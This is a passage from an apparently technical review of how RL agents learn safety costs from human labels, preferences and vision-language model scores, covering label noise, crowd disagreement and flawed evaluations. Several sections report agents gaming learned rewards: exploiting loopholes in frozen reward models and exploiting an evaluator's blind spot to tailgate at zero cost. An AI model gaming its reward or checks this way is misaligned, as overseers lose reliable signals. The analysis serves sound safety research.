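| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |

These are good results, but a script with access to the true cost made all the comparisons and labels. Most of the recordings it compared also came from an agent trained on the true cost, and nobody would have such an agent if the cost function were really unknown.

People supplied the preferences in only one experiment, a preliminary test on a small language model. An AI judge rated the small model's answers more harmless than the comparison model's in 82.1% of cases with PbCRL and 76.5% with the standard method.

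### Does the dead zone find the right level of cost?

Li and colleagues prove only that, from the same starting point, an unsafe run always has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. The proof holds for any positive δ, even one that is far too large. It also treats the cost of each run as a separate number, but in a real network, changing one run's cost changes the costs of others.

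Their experiments with different values show how much the choice matters:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, true cost (limit 20) | 28.1 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Goal, reward | 24.6 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| Push, true cost (limit 35) | 42.5 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 30.9 |
| Push, reward | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

A larger dead zone δ makes the policy more cautious, and δ = 1 happens to suit both tasks. The researchers could see this because they knew the true cost. They couldn't have seen it from the learned function's accuracy on safety labels, which on Goal rose slightly from 84% at δ = 0 to 88% at δ = 2, where the policy was already more cautious than necessary.

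PbCRL can adjust δ without knowing the true cost. During training, it compares the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe with the share the evaluator labels unsafe, and changes δ to bring the two closer. But these shares don't reflect how bad the unsafe runs are. In the four-run example, the standard model correctly predicts that one run in four is unsafe, so PbCRL would leave δ unchanged even though the average is on the wrong side of the limit.

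In practice, PbCRL's costs came closer to the right level than the theory guarantees. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 on all six tasks, its average costs ranged from 17.8 to 20.7. PbCRL is promising, but someone using it on a new task should still have an evaluator check how severe the worst runs are before trusting the average.

### What stops and comparisons can reveal

A stop is easy to give, but many different cost functions could explain it. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how well different kinds of feedback narrow down what a person wants. They studied rewards instead of safety costs and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each piece of feedback rules out some possible weights.

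In their model, a stop means that the person would rather have the agent stay where it is than carry on. A comparison can involve any two runs, so it can provide information that a stop does not. For example, suppose the danger of a drive is a × (steps spent tailgating) + b × (steps spent speeding). If a person stops a car that was about to tailgate for two steps and speed for five, this shows that 2a + 5b is large enough to outweigh the progress the car would have made, but not whether tailgating or speeding is worse. If the person instead judges a drive with two steps of tailgating to be more dangerous than one with five steps of speeding, then 2a > 5b, so a step of tailgating is more than two and a half times as bad as a step of speeding.

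With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set of possible rewards, stops left the largest, and corrections and demonstrations fell in between. With only five pieces of each kind of feedback, stops still left the largest set, but demonstrations left the smallest because one demonstration rules out many alternatives at once.

This is a good reason to prefer comparisons for learning how different dangers weigh against each other, but it doesn't settle whether comparisons or stops are better for learning a safety constraint. In the analysis, a stop counts as a choice between stopping and continuing, whereas Gelo and colleagues treat it as a verdict that the run is unsafe. Such a verdict helps locate the limit, which no number of comparisons can do.

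Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If the car only drives on dry roads, no number of stops or comparisons will reveal how much worse tailgating is on ice.

### When preferences mix safety with success

PbCRL assumes that evaluators compare runs purely on safety. Ordinary preferences usually also reflect what people want the agent to do, which can differ even among people who agree about safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* models each person's judgment as a personal term that depends on their goal, plus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step.

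The paper proves that when K is more than twice the largest amount that the personal part could contribute over a whole run, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. With unlimited preference data, a single score learned from everyone's preferences together then also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. For a run of 100 steps with at most 1 point of personal reward per step, K would have to exceed 200. This is a strong assumption, and a passenger who would accept a moment of tailgating to catch a train doesn't meet it.

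Even when the assumption holds, the learned score reflects more than safety. The paper proves that if one group supplies a large enough share of the preferences, the score ranks all runs exactly as that group would, so it reflects the group's personal goals too. The required share is between half and nearly all of the data, depending on how the group ranks the runs that people disagree about.

In one simulated running task, the majority wanted the agent to stand still and a minority wanted it to run at a speed of 5, while both wanted it to avoid forbidden areas. The majority supplied ten times as much data. Safe runs correctly received higher learned scores, but standing still also scored too high. If an engineer added this score to the reward for a new task that involved running, it would discourage the agent from running. Lowering the score's weight would also weaken the safety signal,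 and the paper's experimental results depended heavily on this weight.

The paper uses the preferences to learn a set of skills, which are short patterns of behaviour that suit different people's goals but should all be safe. A second policy then learns which skill to use at each moment, using only the new task's reward, so the two scores are never added. In the experiments, this greatly reduced safety costs, earned about as much reward as methods that had the true safety signal, and coped better with unequal amounts of data from different groups. However, the agent can only combine skills that the preferences covered, so a task that needs an unfamiliar manoeuvre may require new feedback.

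## How do the two sources err, and what do their errors do to the learned cost?

Most of the learned cost functions described so far came from error-free labels, because a script generated the labels from the true cost. Real evaluators miss violations and raise false alarms. The effect of these mistakes on the learned cost depends less on how many there are than on whether the evaluator keeps making the same ones.

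### Who gave the labels

| Study | Who or what gave the labels | Part played by real people |
|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues (RLSF) | A script with access to the true cost | None |
| Low and colleagues (TraCeS) | A script with access to the true cost and the limit | One annotator marked falls in a small test |
| Gelo and colleagues (Redistribution-based Cost Inference) | An automated evaluator that applied a distance or hazard-zone rule | None |
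| Li and colleagues (PbCRL) | A script with access to the true cost | Preferences in a preliminary test on a language model |
| Poletti and colleagues | A simulated observer that followed a formula | 100 volunteers judged recordings in a separate study |
| Saunders and colleagues (*Trial without Error*) | Two of the paper's authors, then a classifier that imitated them | The two authors |
| Zhu and colleagues | Human experts, who graded their own takeovers | All takeovers and grades |

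There is almost no evidence from tests with human labels for the first four methods, which turn labels on segments or whole runs into costs. Scripted labels are still a sensible start because they show whether a method can recover a known cost function from accurate labels, and a method that fails this test is unlikely to do better with people. But scripted labels can't show how often people miss violations, which ones they miss, or whether what they consider dangerous matches the benchmark's definition.

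Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, list three ways their scripted labels differ from human ones. The script gives exact scores, whereas people find it easier to rank runs or call them good or bad. It can label everything, whereas people's time is expensive. It also makes no mistakes, whereas people do. Researchers can program mistakes into a script, but they must choose what kind, and that choice largely determines the result.

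### What scattered mistakes do to RLSF's estimate

In RLSF, p is the share of a state's appearances that fall in segments labelled safe, and a state with p below one half gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues analyse this estimate only for perfect labels. The calculation below follows from their formula but is not in their paper.

The missed-violation rate m is the share of unsafe segments that the evaluator labels safe. The false-alarm rate f is the share of safe segments that it labels unsafe. For now, we assume that mistakes occur at random, whatever the segment contains.

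An unsafe state occurs only in unsafe segments, and the evaluator labels a fraction m of those safe. So

p (unsafe state) = m,

and the state still gets a cost of 1 as long as m is below one half.

A safe state can occur in both kinds of segment. If a fraction q of its appearances are in truly safe segments, then

p (safe state) = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m.

The first term counts the safe segments that the evaluator labels correctly, and the second counts the unsafe segments that the evaluator misses.

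Suppose pulling out to overtake is harmless, 60% of its appearances are in safe segments, and m = 0.1. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2, p is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, so the state correctly gets no cost. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3, p falls to 0.46, and the learned function penalises every overtake. The table gives p for a safe state, with m = 0.1 throughout.

| Share of appearances in safe segments (q) | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.3 |
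|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

When each segment is a single step, q is always 1. The evaluator could mislabel almost half of the safe steps and almost half of the unsafe ones, and with enough data the estimate would still fall on the correct side of one half. Short segments therefore protect against both false alarms and the overestimation bias.

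Missed violations also raise p for safe states that share a segment with a dangerous state, which slightly reduces the overestimation.

They also break RLSF's safety proof, which needs p to be exactly 0 for every unsafe state. But the proof's conclusion still holds if p is below one half for those states, which will be true with enough data if the evaluator catches each kind of violation more than half the time.

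The "enough data" condition matters, though. Suppose m is 0.2 and an unsafe state appears in only three labelled segments. The evaluator has a 10% chance of labelling at least two of them safe, in which case the state gets no cost. With 21 appearances, the chance of a safe majority falls to about 0.1%. RLSF limits this repetition because it requests labels only for runs with enough unfamiliar states. Familiar states still get new labels when they appear in such runs, and the neural network pools similar states, so the problem is probably worst for rare hazards that don't resemble other states.

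Moving the threshold can also help. Subtracting the two formulas gives a gap of q(1 − f − m) between safe and unsafe states. In the example where overtaking got a cost by mistake, p was 0.46 for the safe state and 0.10 for an unsafe one, so a threshold of 0.3 would have separated them. Choosing the threshold is difficult because q and m vary from state to state and nobody knows them in advance.

### A hazard that the evaluator usually misses

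When mistakes depend on what the segment contains, the learned cost can miss a whole type of violation. Suppose an evaluator sees 1,000 unsafe segments, of which 950 contain a car cutting in and 50 contain only tailgating. The evaluator misses 2% of the first kind and 80% of the second. That makes 59 misses, so the evaluator catches 94% of all violations. But p for tailgating is 0.8, so its learned cost is 0. A policy can then tailgate for the whole drive without using any of its cost limit, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

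More labels from the same evaluator won't fix this, because the estimate settles at 0.8. Repeated visits normally correct a cost that is too low, but here the evaluator causes the error, so further visits mostly add more "safe" labels.

The evaluator's overall accuracy also gets worse as the policy exploits the gap. If tailgating grows to nine tenths of all unsafe segments, the same evaluator misses 72% of violations instead of 6%. An accuracy check on early recordings is therefore a poor guide to accuracy later in training. Measuring the miss rate separately for each kind of hazard is more useful, but it only works for hazards that somebody has thought of.

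A tired observer makes both random and systematic mistakes. Someone who looks away for a moment misses whatever is on the screen. If this raises the miss rate from 5% in the first half of a shift to 35% in the second, the average is 20%, which RLSF can tolerate given enough data. But fatigue probably affects subtle hazards more than crashes. If a fresh observer misses 30% of tailgating and a tired one misses 80%, an equal mix of their labels marks tailgating as safe 55% of the time, so the learned function gives it no cost.

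The order of review also matters, because new manoeuvres tend to appear late in training. If observers review recordings in the order the agent made them, they may see the newest hazards only once they are tired. Shuffling the recordings within a batch or giving different batches to different people partly avoids this.

Unlike a human, an automatic rule gives the same output for the same input, apart from sensor noise, so it either always registers the violation in a given state or never does. For a sudden swerve that stays outside the Driver ellipse, m is 1 and p is 1. Extra recordings only make the network more confident that swerving is safe.

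One advantage of rules is that their mistakes are easy to fix once someone notices them. An engineer can change the formula and relabel every stored recording overnight. With human labels, someone has to watch the recordings again, as Saunders and colleagues did for their Road Runner agent.

People and rules tend to miss different things, so it makes sense to treat a segment as unsafe if either one does. If a person catches 70% of the swerves that the rule can't register, the miss rate for swerves falls from 100% to 30%, which is low enough for RLSF to assign them a cost. But this also produces more false alarms. If the person and the rule each wrongly flag 10% of safe segments, independently of each other, together they flag 19%. With long segments, that is close to the level at which harmless overtaking gets a cost.

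### Random mistakes can hide how bad the worst runs are

Scattered mistakes do less harm in RLSF than in other methods because RLSF's costs are only 0 or 1. PbCRL also has to learn how much worse one run is than another, which it estimates partly from how consistently the evaluator prefers the safer run.

Suppose an evaluator picks the wrong run 10% of the time, however obvious the answer is. If the evaluator compares the same two runs many times, the best-fitting cost difference in the standard Bradley-Terry model is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, whether the worse run was a scrape or a pile-up. At an error rate of 25%, the difference is only 1.1. Comparisons with runs of intermediate danger can increase the learned difference, but only if the data contain such runs. A policy whose danger comes from a few terrible runs can therefore look safer on average than it is, and more answers of the same quality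 don't correct this.

A simple partial remedy is to assume that the annotator sometimes answers at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) assumes that this happens 10% of the time. If the reward model's probability for a choice is P, training uses 0.9P + 0.05. The annotator then has at least a 5% chance of picking the worse clip, however large the difference in predicted reward, so a few wrong answers no longer force the model to shrink that difference. This works best if the assumed error rate is about right. It doesn't help with a mistake that the annotator makes consistently, because the model will treat that as a real preference.

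### Contractors and a script label the same games

The direct comparisons between human and scripted labels concern rewards, not safety costs, but they are still the best available evidence on what changes when people do the labeling instead of a script.

Ibarz and colleagues built on Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, in which a neural network learns a reward from choices between pairs of short clips. They applied it to nine Atari games, with clips of 1.7 seconds and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Their agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. In most experiments, a script chose the clip with the higher game score. In others, the choices were made by contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, who were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips.

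In most games, the agents did about equally well with either kind of label. Human labels were better only in Beamrider, and they were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. To find out how much such mistakes mattered, the researchers made the script give wrong answers at various rates. Mistakes at the contractors' rate had little effect in most games, as expected if scattered errors average out. They did significant damage only in Montezuma's Revenge.

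The rest of the gap arose because the contractors' preferences differed from what the score measured. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. To encourage exploration, the contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

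Whether these labels count as errors depends on what one takes as the truth. The experiment uses the game score as the standard, and by that standard a person who dislikes deaths is wrong. If the aim had been a safety cost, that person would have been a better judge than the score. Still, the passive agent is a warning, because cost functions are also known to produce policies that avoid danger by doing nothing. The ball-hitting labels have a counterpart in driving, where an observer who marks every hard stop as unsafe because it feels unpleasant would teach a car not to brake for pedestrians.

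Ibarz and colleagues also studied errors in the network rather than in the labels. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games, the new agents learned to exploit loopholes, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. These exploits did not persist when labelling continued during training, because annotators could mark the bad behaviour once the agent showed it often enough. A learned cost function probably also needs continued labelling if someone reuses it to train a new agent. This labelling corrects only exploits that the evaluator recognises as bad.

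### When observers disagree

Many recent experiments include mistakes in their scripted labels, but those mistakes may be unrealistically easy to handle. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested five ways of learning a reward from about 70 comparisons, using a script that gave wrong answers roughly 5% to 15% of the time. Three of the five methods clearly did better when they chose informative questions than when they asked random ones.

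Zhou and Biyik then used labels that Yuan and colleagues had collected from crowd workers in 2023. No method predicted these labels well, including those that had coped with a script's random mistakes, and selecting which questions to ask did not improve any method's predictions. They suspect that the workers had different preferences, so no single reward could fit all of their answers. They did not test this explanation, and carelessness may also have contributed.

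When reviewers label single steps and disagree about what is safe, RLSF's threshold of one half amounts to a majority vote on each state. If 60% of them consider a brisk lane change acceptable, p is 0.6 and the lane change gets no cost. A designer who wants to protect cautious passengers could raise the threshold to 0.8, which would give a cost to any state that more than a fifth of reviewers call unsafe. When segments are long, the higher threshold would also penalise many safe states.

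Asking several people about the same segment and combining their answers is the usual defence against mistakes. It works very well if the mistakes are independent. If 15 people are each wrong 25% of the time, their majority is wrong only 1.7% of the time. But voting makes a mistake more likely when most people tend to make it. If each of the 15 has an 80% chance of missing a particular hazard, the majority misses it 99.6% of the time.

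*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) gives more weight to the votes of people it estimates to be more reliable. It infers each person's reliability from how their answers vary together with everyone else's, without any correct answers to check against. The paper simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% it cites from an earlier study of real people. The weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. The advantage was larger when some members were much less reliable than others.

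The technique assumes independent errors and needs everybody to answer every question. It can also make someone who notices a danger that the rest of the group overlooks look unreliable, which is a problem for safety. In one experiment, 11 simulated people wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights of the two groups fell on roughly opposite sides of zero, and a negative weight counts a person's vote in reverse. Reversing votes is reasonable if the four are malicious or confused, but it discards the most valuable labels if they are, for example, the only cyclists on a panel of drivers.

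The same weights can show that a minority exists. Chhan and colleagues split a simulated crowd of 150 into two groups using only the weights, then combined the answers within each group. The labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. A designer could learn a cost function from each group and require the policy to stay within a limit on both.

Later in training, once the robot had learned to move forward and jump at the same time, both groups preferred the same runs, and the weights no longer separated them. So observers who agree about a well-trained policy may still have different standards, and they can disagree again when the policy starts to do something new.

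### Standards that shift

A single observer can also be inconsistent in ways that random noise doesn't capture. Early and colleagues point out that what people have already seen of a run affects how they judge the next moment. Psychologists have found, for example, that people who look back on an experience give extra weight to its most intense moment and to its end. Most methods assume instead that the evaluator judges each step on its own and adds up the results.

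A passenger who has just had a fright may feel unsafe for the next half-minute, even when the car is driving well. These false alarms cluster on whatever the car does after a near miss, which is usually to slow down and open up a gap. With q = 0.6 and m = 0.1, a false-alarm rate above about 23% is enough for RLSF to give a safe state a cost, so it could penalize the car for recovering from danger.

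Early and colleagues tested models with a memory, which carry a summary of the run so far, against a model that looks only at the current state and action. They designed the tasks to depend on history. In one, a treasure was worth nothing until the agent had collected a key. They then corrupted the labels by swapping the scores of different runs. On nearly every measure, they had to corrupt at least 30% of the labels before the best model with a memory did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels. This suggests that a wrong assumption about how people judge can do more harm than a fair number of random mistakes. But scripts supplied all the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly human verdicts depend on history. TraCeS could in principle learn such a dependence because its network keeps a summary of the run, whereas RLSF's network can't.

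MacGlashan and colleagues found that observers' standards also drift as the agent improves, but RLSF gives old and new labels equal weight. If an observer accepted 300 clumsy lane changes early on and has since rejected 200, p is 0.6 and the manoeuvre still has no cost. The observer would have to reject more than 100 further examples before the learned function reflected the current standard.

Throwing away old labels is risky, since Chirra and colleagues found that a small store of feedback made their policies too conservative. It is probably better to have the observer relabel a sample of old recordings, which measures how far the standard has moved and lets the designer decide which standard to keep. The stricter standard isn't automatically right. The observer may have learned to see dangers they missed at first, or may simply expect more of a car that now drives well.

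### Shifted stops and flipped labels

Gelo and colleagues used the highway task to test how bad labels affect their method, which spreads the cost of a stop over earlier steps. They corrupted the labels in two ways and kept the cost limit that had worked best with clean labels.

First, they moved the stop in each unsafe run up to 15 steps earlier or later, to imitate a person or sensor with imprecise timing. In a separate test, they flipped the labels of a random 20% of runs, marking unsafe runs as safe and adding a stop at a random moment to safe runs.

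In both tests, violations rose less with their method than with two alternatives, one using the raw stop labels and the other using a classifier. They attribute this to how the method smooths errors over many steps. Each condition had three training runs in a simulator, with a script as the evaluator.

The two kinds of corruption affect the method differently. Moving a stop leaves the total cost of the run at 1, so the expected cost of a policy stays the same and only the division among the steps gets blurred. Flipping labels changes the totals. If a fraction s of a policy's runs really end in a violation, the fraction with an unsafe label is

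0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s.

A policy that never violates anything would still seem to fail in 20% of its runs, so no policy could meet a cost limit of 0.1. Anyone who limits the share of stopped runs needs to estimate the false-alarm rate first.

Both tests also used errors that are relatively easy to learn from. The shifts went earlier as often as later, so they cancelled out on average, and the flips were unrelated to what happened in the run. Human stops are more likely to be late than early, as they often were when experts supervised Zhu and colleagues' simulated car. If every stop came ten steps late, the recordings would consistently end after the dangerous moment, and the steps closest to the label would show the car trying to escape. A monitor with a blind spot would be even harder to learn from, because it would never stop the runs that contain the hazard it can't detect. Both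 cases can be tested without human volunteers, using a script that delays its stops or ignores one hazard.

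## Can an AI model take the human observer's place?

A model that interprets images or text could replace the person who labels the agent's behaviour. It doesn't need a formula for danger, doesn't get tired, and costs far less per label than a person. For cars and robots, researchers have mostly tried using scores from vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. The most closely studied of these scores responded to the general look of the scene, not to hazards. Language models that grade text for harm are more reliable, but they still miss some kinds of harm that people notice.

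### How captions become a safety score

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

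To score a simulated race car, Tetteh and Fleming wrote four captions about safe driving, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". For each camera frame, s₊ is the average similarity to the safe captions and s₋ the average similarity to the danger captions. The difference, m = s₊ − s₋, is called the margin. The method also turns the margin into a confidence weight,

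κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|,

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. If s₊ is 0.27 and s₋ is 0.25, the margin is 0.02 and κ is 0.76. If the two similarities swap places, κ is still 0.76, because the formula ignores the sign. So κ measures how clearly CLIP favours one group of captions over the other, whichever group that is. On the racing track, the margin was positive in 99% of frames from the driver's viewpoint, so a fall in κ there nearly always means a smaller margin.

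CLIP stays frozen, meaning it gets no further training for the task. This seems to offer human-like judgment without a person watching the training. Anyone can write eight captions, and a data-centre chip scores a frame in about 7 milliseconds. Unlike a contact-based cost, a caption can also describe a crash that is about to happen.

### Does the score rise before a crash?

In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming claimed that it does. They showed one run on the racing track in which the danger score rose several steps before the collision. They also added the score to the update of the multiplier λ in PPO-Lagrangian:

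new λ = max(0, old λ + η₁(C − d) + η₂(v − τ)).

Here v is the average danger score over a round of training, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and τ = 0.5 is a reference level. Visible danger was meant to raise λ before many collisions had happened. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of catastrophic runs (those whose cost was more than four times the limit) fell from 41% to 26% on the medium setting.

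A larger study by Tetteh and Fleming in September 2026 did not confirm this. With a stricter evaluation, the method helped only on the hardest setting and did harm on the easiest:

| MetaDrive setting | Catastrophic runs, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophic runs, with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
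| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

Tetteh and Fleming could not explain the increase on Easy. The improvement on Hard is also less certain than its interval suggests. When they trained the same method twice on four of the Hard seeds, the two sets of policies differed by 11.5 points, nearly as much as the improvement.

They then used 360 runs on the racing track to test whether the danger score gives early warning of collisions. For each frame without contact, they recorded whether a collision followed within a given number of steps, from 1 to 40. If the score gave warning, a frame shortly before a collision should usually score higher than a frame with no collision coming. With a useless score, this would happen about half the time. Across 96 comparisons, covering the danger score and three related CLIP signals, it happened between 15% and just under 50% of the time, so the danger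 score was usually lower before a crash. They did not measure the score's timing on MetaDrive.

The new term in the update had almost no effect. The average danger score on the racing track was 0.624 and η₂ was 0.01, so the term added 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) ≈ 0.001, while the gap between the cost and its limit was typically about 15. Removing the term would have changed λ by less than 0.0004 in every run.

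A larger η₂ would not have provided a warning either. The update uses an average over 20,000 steps, which is the same whether the score rises before or after the collisions, so even a perfect danger detector would not help. The improvement on Hard probably came from another part of the method, a small reward bonus equal to κ times the similarity to the safe captions.

### Testing the score on policies that never saw it

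A lower collision rate can't show what a safety score measures, because a policy can improve for other reasons. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming examined the score separately from its effect on driving. They recorded 180 runs on the racing track, using three policies trained without CLIP, and scored the frames afterwards, so the score couldn't have influenced how the cars drove or when they crashed. They found 130 contacts that followed at least 20 contact-free steps, and compared the frames before each contact with a contact-free moment from the same run.

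The confidence weight κ fell about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact and stayed low. It still fell when the comparison included only frames with a similar distance to the nearest obstacle, direction and time to contact, so the score contains some information about upcoming collisions.

One explanation is that CLIP recognises the approaching obstacle. Another is that the car has already drifted out of line, so the picture no longer looks like a racecar on a track, which is the scene that all eight captions describe. Several tests favour the scene explanation:

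- **Distance.** The score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was far away, but only by 0.34 when it was near, which is too little to distinguish from no change. A hazard detector should do the opposite. (The researchers did not test the difference between the two figures.)
- **Negation.** They rewrote the safe captions to mean the opposite, for example that the racecar is not centred and not driving safely. The similarity to these captions fell by 0.51 before contact, compared with 0.53 for the originals.
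- **Nonsense.** Captions such as "the racecar is made of cheese" gave a fall of 0.36, although the interval just included zero. Captions about unrelated scenes, such as a bowl of fruit, gave a rise of 0.44.
- **No contrast.** Averaging the similarity to all eight captions, with no distinction between safe and dangerous, kept 73% of the effect.

The caption about a car colliding with obstacles hardly changed before a collision. The caption about a car off the track changed most.

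The result also depended on the camera angle. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same moments from four viewpoints, using ten policies, and found a clear fall in the score only from the driver's seat. In a navigation task with flat hazard zones on the floor, the signal appeared only from overhead. In another task, it appeared in three of the four views. In MetaDrive's top-down view, it was absent across 416 contacts. They found no rule that predicts which camera will work, so anyone using such a score would have to retest it for each camera and environment.

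### A constant does as well

The October study also trained new agents on MetaDrive Hard to test whether κ must follow what the camera shows for the reward bonus to work. Some agents received the real κ, some received a constant 0.85, its average value, and others received κ values recorded on a different drive.

| Confidence weight κ | Catastrophic runs |
|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 28.1% |
| Real κ from the current frame | 19.2% |
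| Constant 0.85 | 17.6% |
| κ replayed from another drive | 21.0% |

The constant did at least as well as the real weight. With 10 to 15 training runs per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that κ helped by detecting danger.

The test replaced only the weight. If the bonus was the same as in September, κ still multiplied a CLIP similarity that depended on the current frame. But these similarities vary very little, and storing them at lower numerical precision leaves only about 17 distinct values. The bonus may therefore have added roughly the same small amount at every step, which could encourage a car to prolong its drive instead of finishing it. This would fit the earlier finding that many of the CLIP-trained cars had no cost and hardly any reward, but nobody has tested this explanation.

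### Four defects in the evaluation

Tetteh and Fleming also found four problems in their test set-up, which combined Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and MetaDrive. Other users of these tools could easily run into the same problems.

1. **Test roads came from the training set.** MetaDrive divides the requested scenario number by the size of the scenario pool and uses the remainder. With a pool of 100, scenario 10,007 is really scenario 7. In June, the researchers had noticed this and enlarged the pool to 10,000, but 10,007 leaves a remainder of 7 there too. None of their MetaDrive results therefore measure driving on unseen roads.
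2. **Traffic changed at every reset.** Two runs of the same policy on the same scenario met different cars, so the comparison was not like for like until they fixed the traffic.
3. **Replays depended on the hardware.** Five replays on the original group of machines matched the recordings exactly, while none of seven replays on other machines did.
4. **The logged reward included the CLIP bonus.** In nine racing runs, the bonus made up more than 99% of the logged reward. The June study had presented its main method as the only one to combine substantial reward with an acceptable cost, on the strength of a logged reward of 31.8. Without the bonus, the reward was 0.06.

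The bonus in the log is the most serious of these, because it made cars that were going almost nowhere look successful.

### Would a newer model do better?

Most of these tests used the smallest of three models, a version of CLIP from 2021. A larger CLIP behaved differently on the same captions and frames, with its danger score rising by 0.84 standard deviations before contact. This may be partly because the larger model separates the captions better. In the small model, a safe caption is as similar to a danger caption as to another safe one. Giving the small model just two clearly different descriptions also made its danger score rise.

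The third model, Qwen2-VL-7B, can answer questions about images. Tetteh and Fleming asked it whether each frame showed what a caption described, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The danger score rose before contact, but less reliably than with the larger CLIP. They did not repeat the distance and negation tests on Qwen2-VL-7B or the larger CLIP, so it is unclear whether the rise comes from detecting hazards.

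Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, used a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and asked it more specific questions. Their agents are robots that follow written instructions using camera images. For each frame, the model rates several aspects of danger from 0 to 1, and the method adds the ratings with fixed weights. The weights below are theirs, and the ratings are made up:

| Aspect | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
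|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the nearest obstacle | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Movement towards an obstacle | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Contact with an obstacle | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle hidden from view | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lack of room to manoeuvre | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total (out of 19) | | | 10.8 |

A total of 10.8 can't be classed as safe or unsafe until someone decides where danger begins. Tayal and Nambi set that point using one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. They apply the label to every frame of the run, as RLSF does, and fit a curve that turns the total into a probability of danger. Their method therefore still needs labels from a source other than the AI model, but only one per run.

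In five simulated environments, the robots had 21% to 74% lower safety costs than with SafeVLA, an earlier method based on PPO-Lagrangian. (The paper gives an average reduction of 57%, although the costs it lists imply an average of about 47%.) But the new method also changed the learning algorithm. It ignores cost while the robot is in a state from which it can stay safe, and ignores reward otherwise. A fairer test of the AI ratings keeps that algorithm and replaces the ratings with a plain collision signal:

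| Task | Safe success, collision signal | Safe success, AI ratings | Cost, collision signal | Cost, AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Safe success means the robot reached its goal without any violation. On two tasks the AI ratings raised safe success by 20 points or more, but they also more than doubled the average cost. On those tasks, the collision signal seems to have made the robots so cautious that they often failed to reach the goal. On a simple car task where the true distance to each obstacle was known, the AI ratings gave 32% safe success, close to the 38% achieved with the true distance.

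These results are more promising than those with CLIP, but they don't include the October tests on policies that were never given the score. Tayal and Nambi report that models smaller than Qwen3-VL-8B failed on rare frames, so size matters. Qwen3-VL-8B is itself small compared with the best models of late 2026, which might do considerably better.

Timing may remain difficult for an AI observer. *CrashSight* (2026) tested eight vision-language models on roadside recordings of real crashes. The models described the scenes well but struggled to identify the order of events and the cause of the crash. An observer must identify both to mark the lane change that led to a collision ten seconds later.

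### Training a model to predict collisions

Another option is to train a model on examples of danger instead of relying on what it learned from captions. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) trains a video model to anticipate collisions using 40,000 dashcam clips. The model did better than earlier accident detectors and non-commercial collision-warning systems. The paper argues that the general knowledge in models trained on appearance or language transfers poorly to dashcam video, whereas its model learns the movements that come before a crash. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) trains a small vision-language model on collision videos and has it identify when the collision happens.

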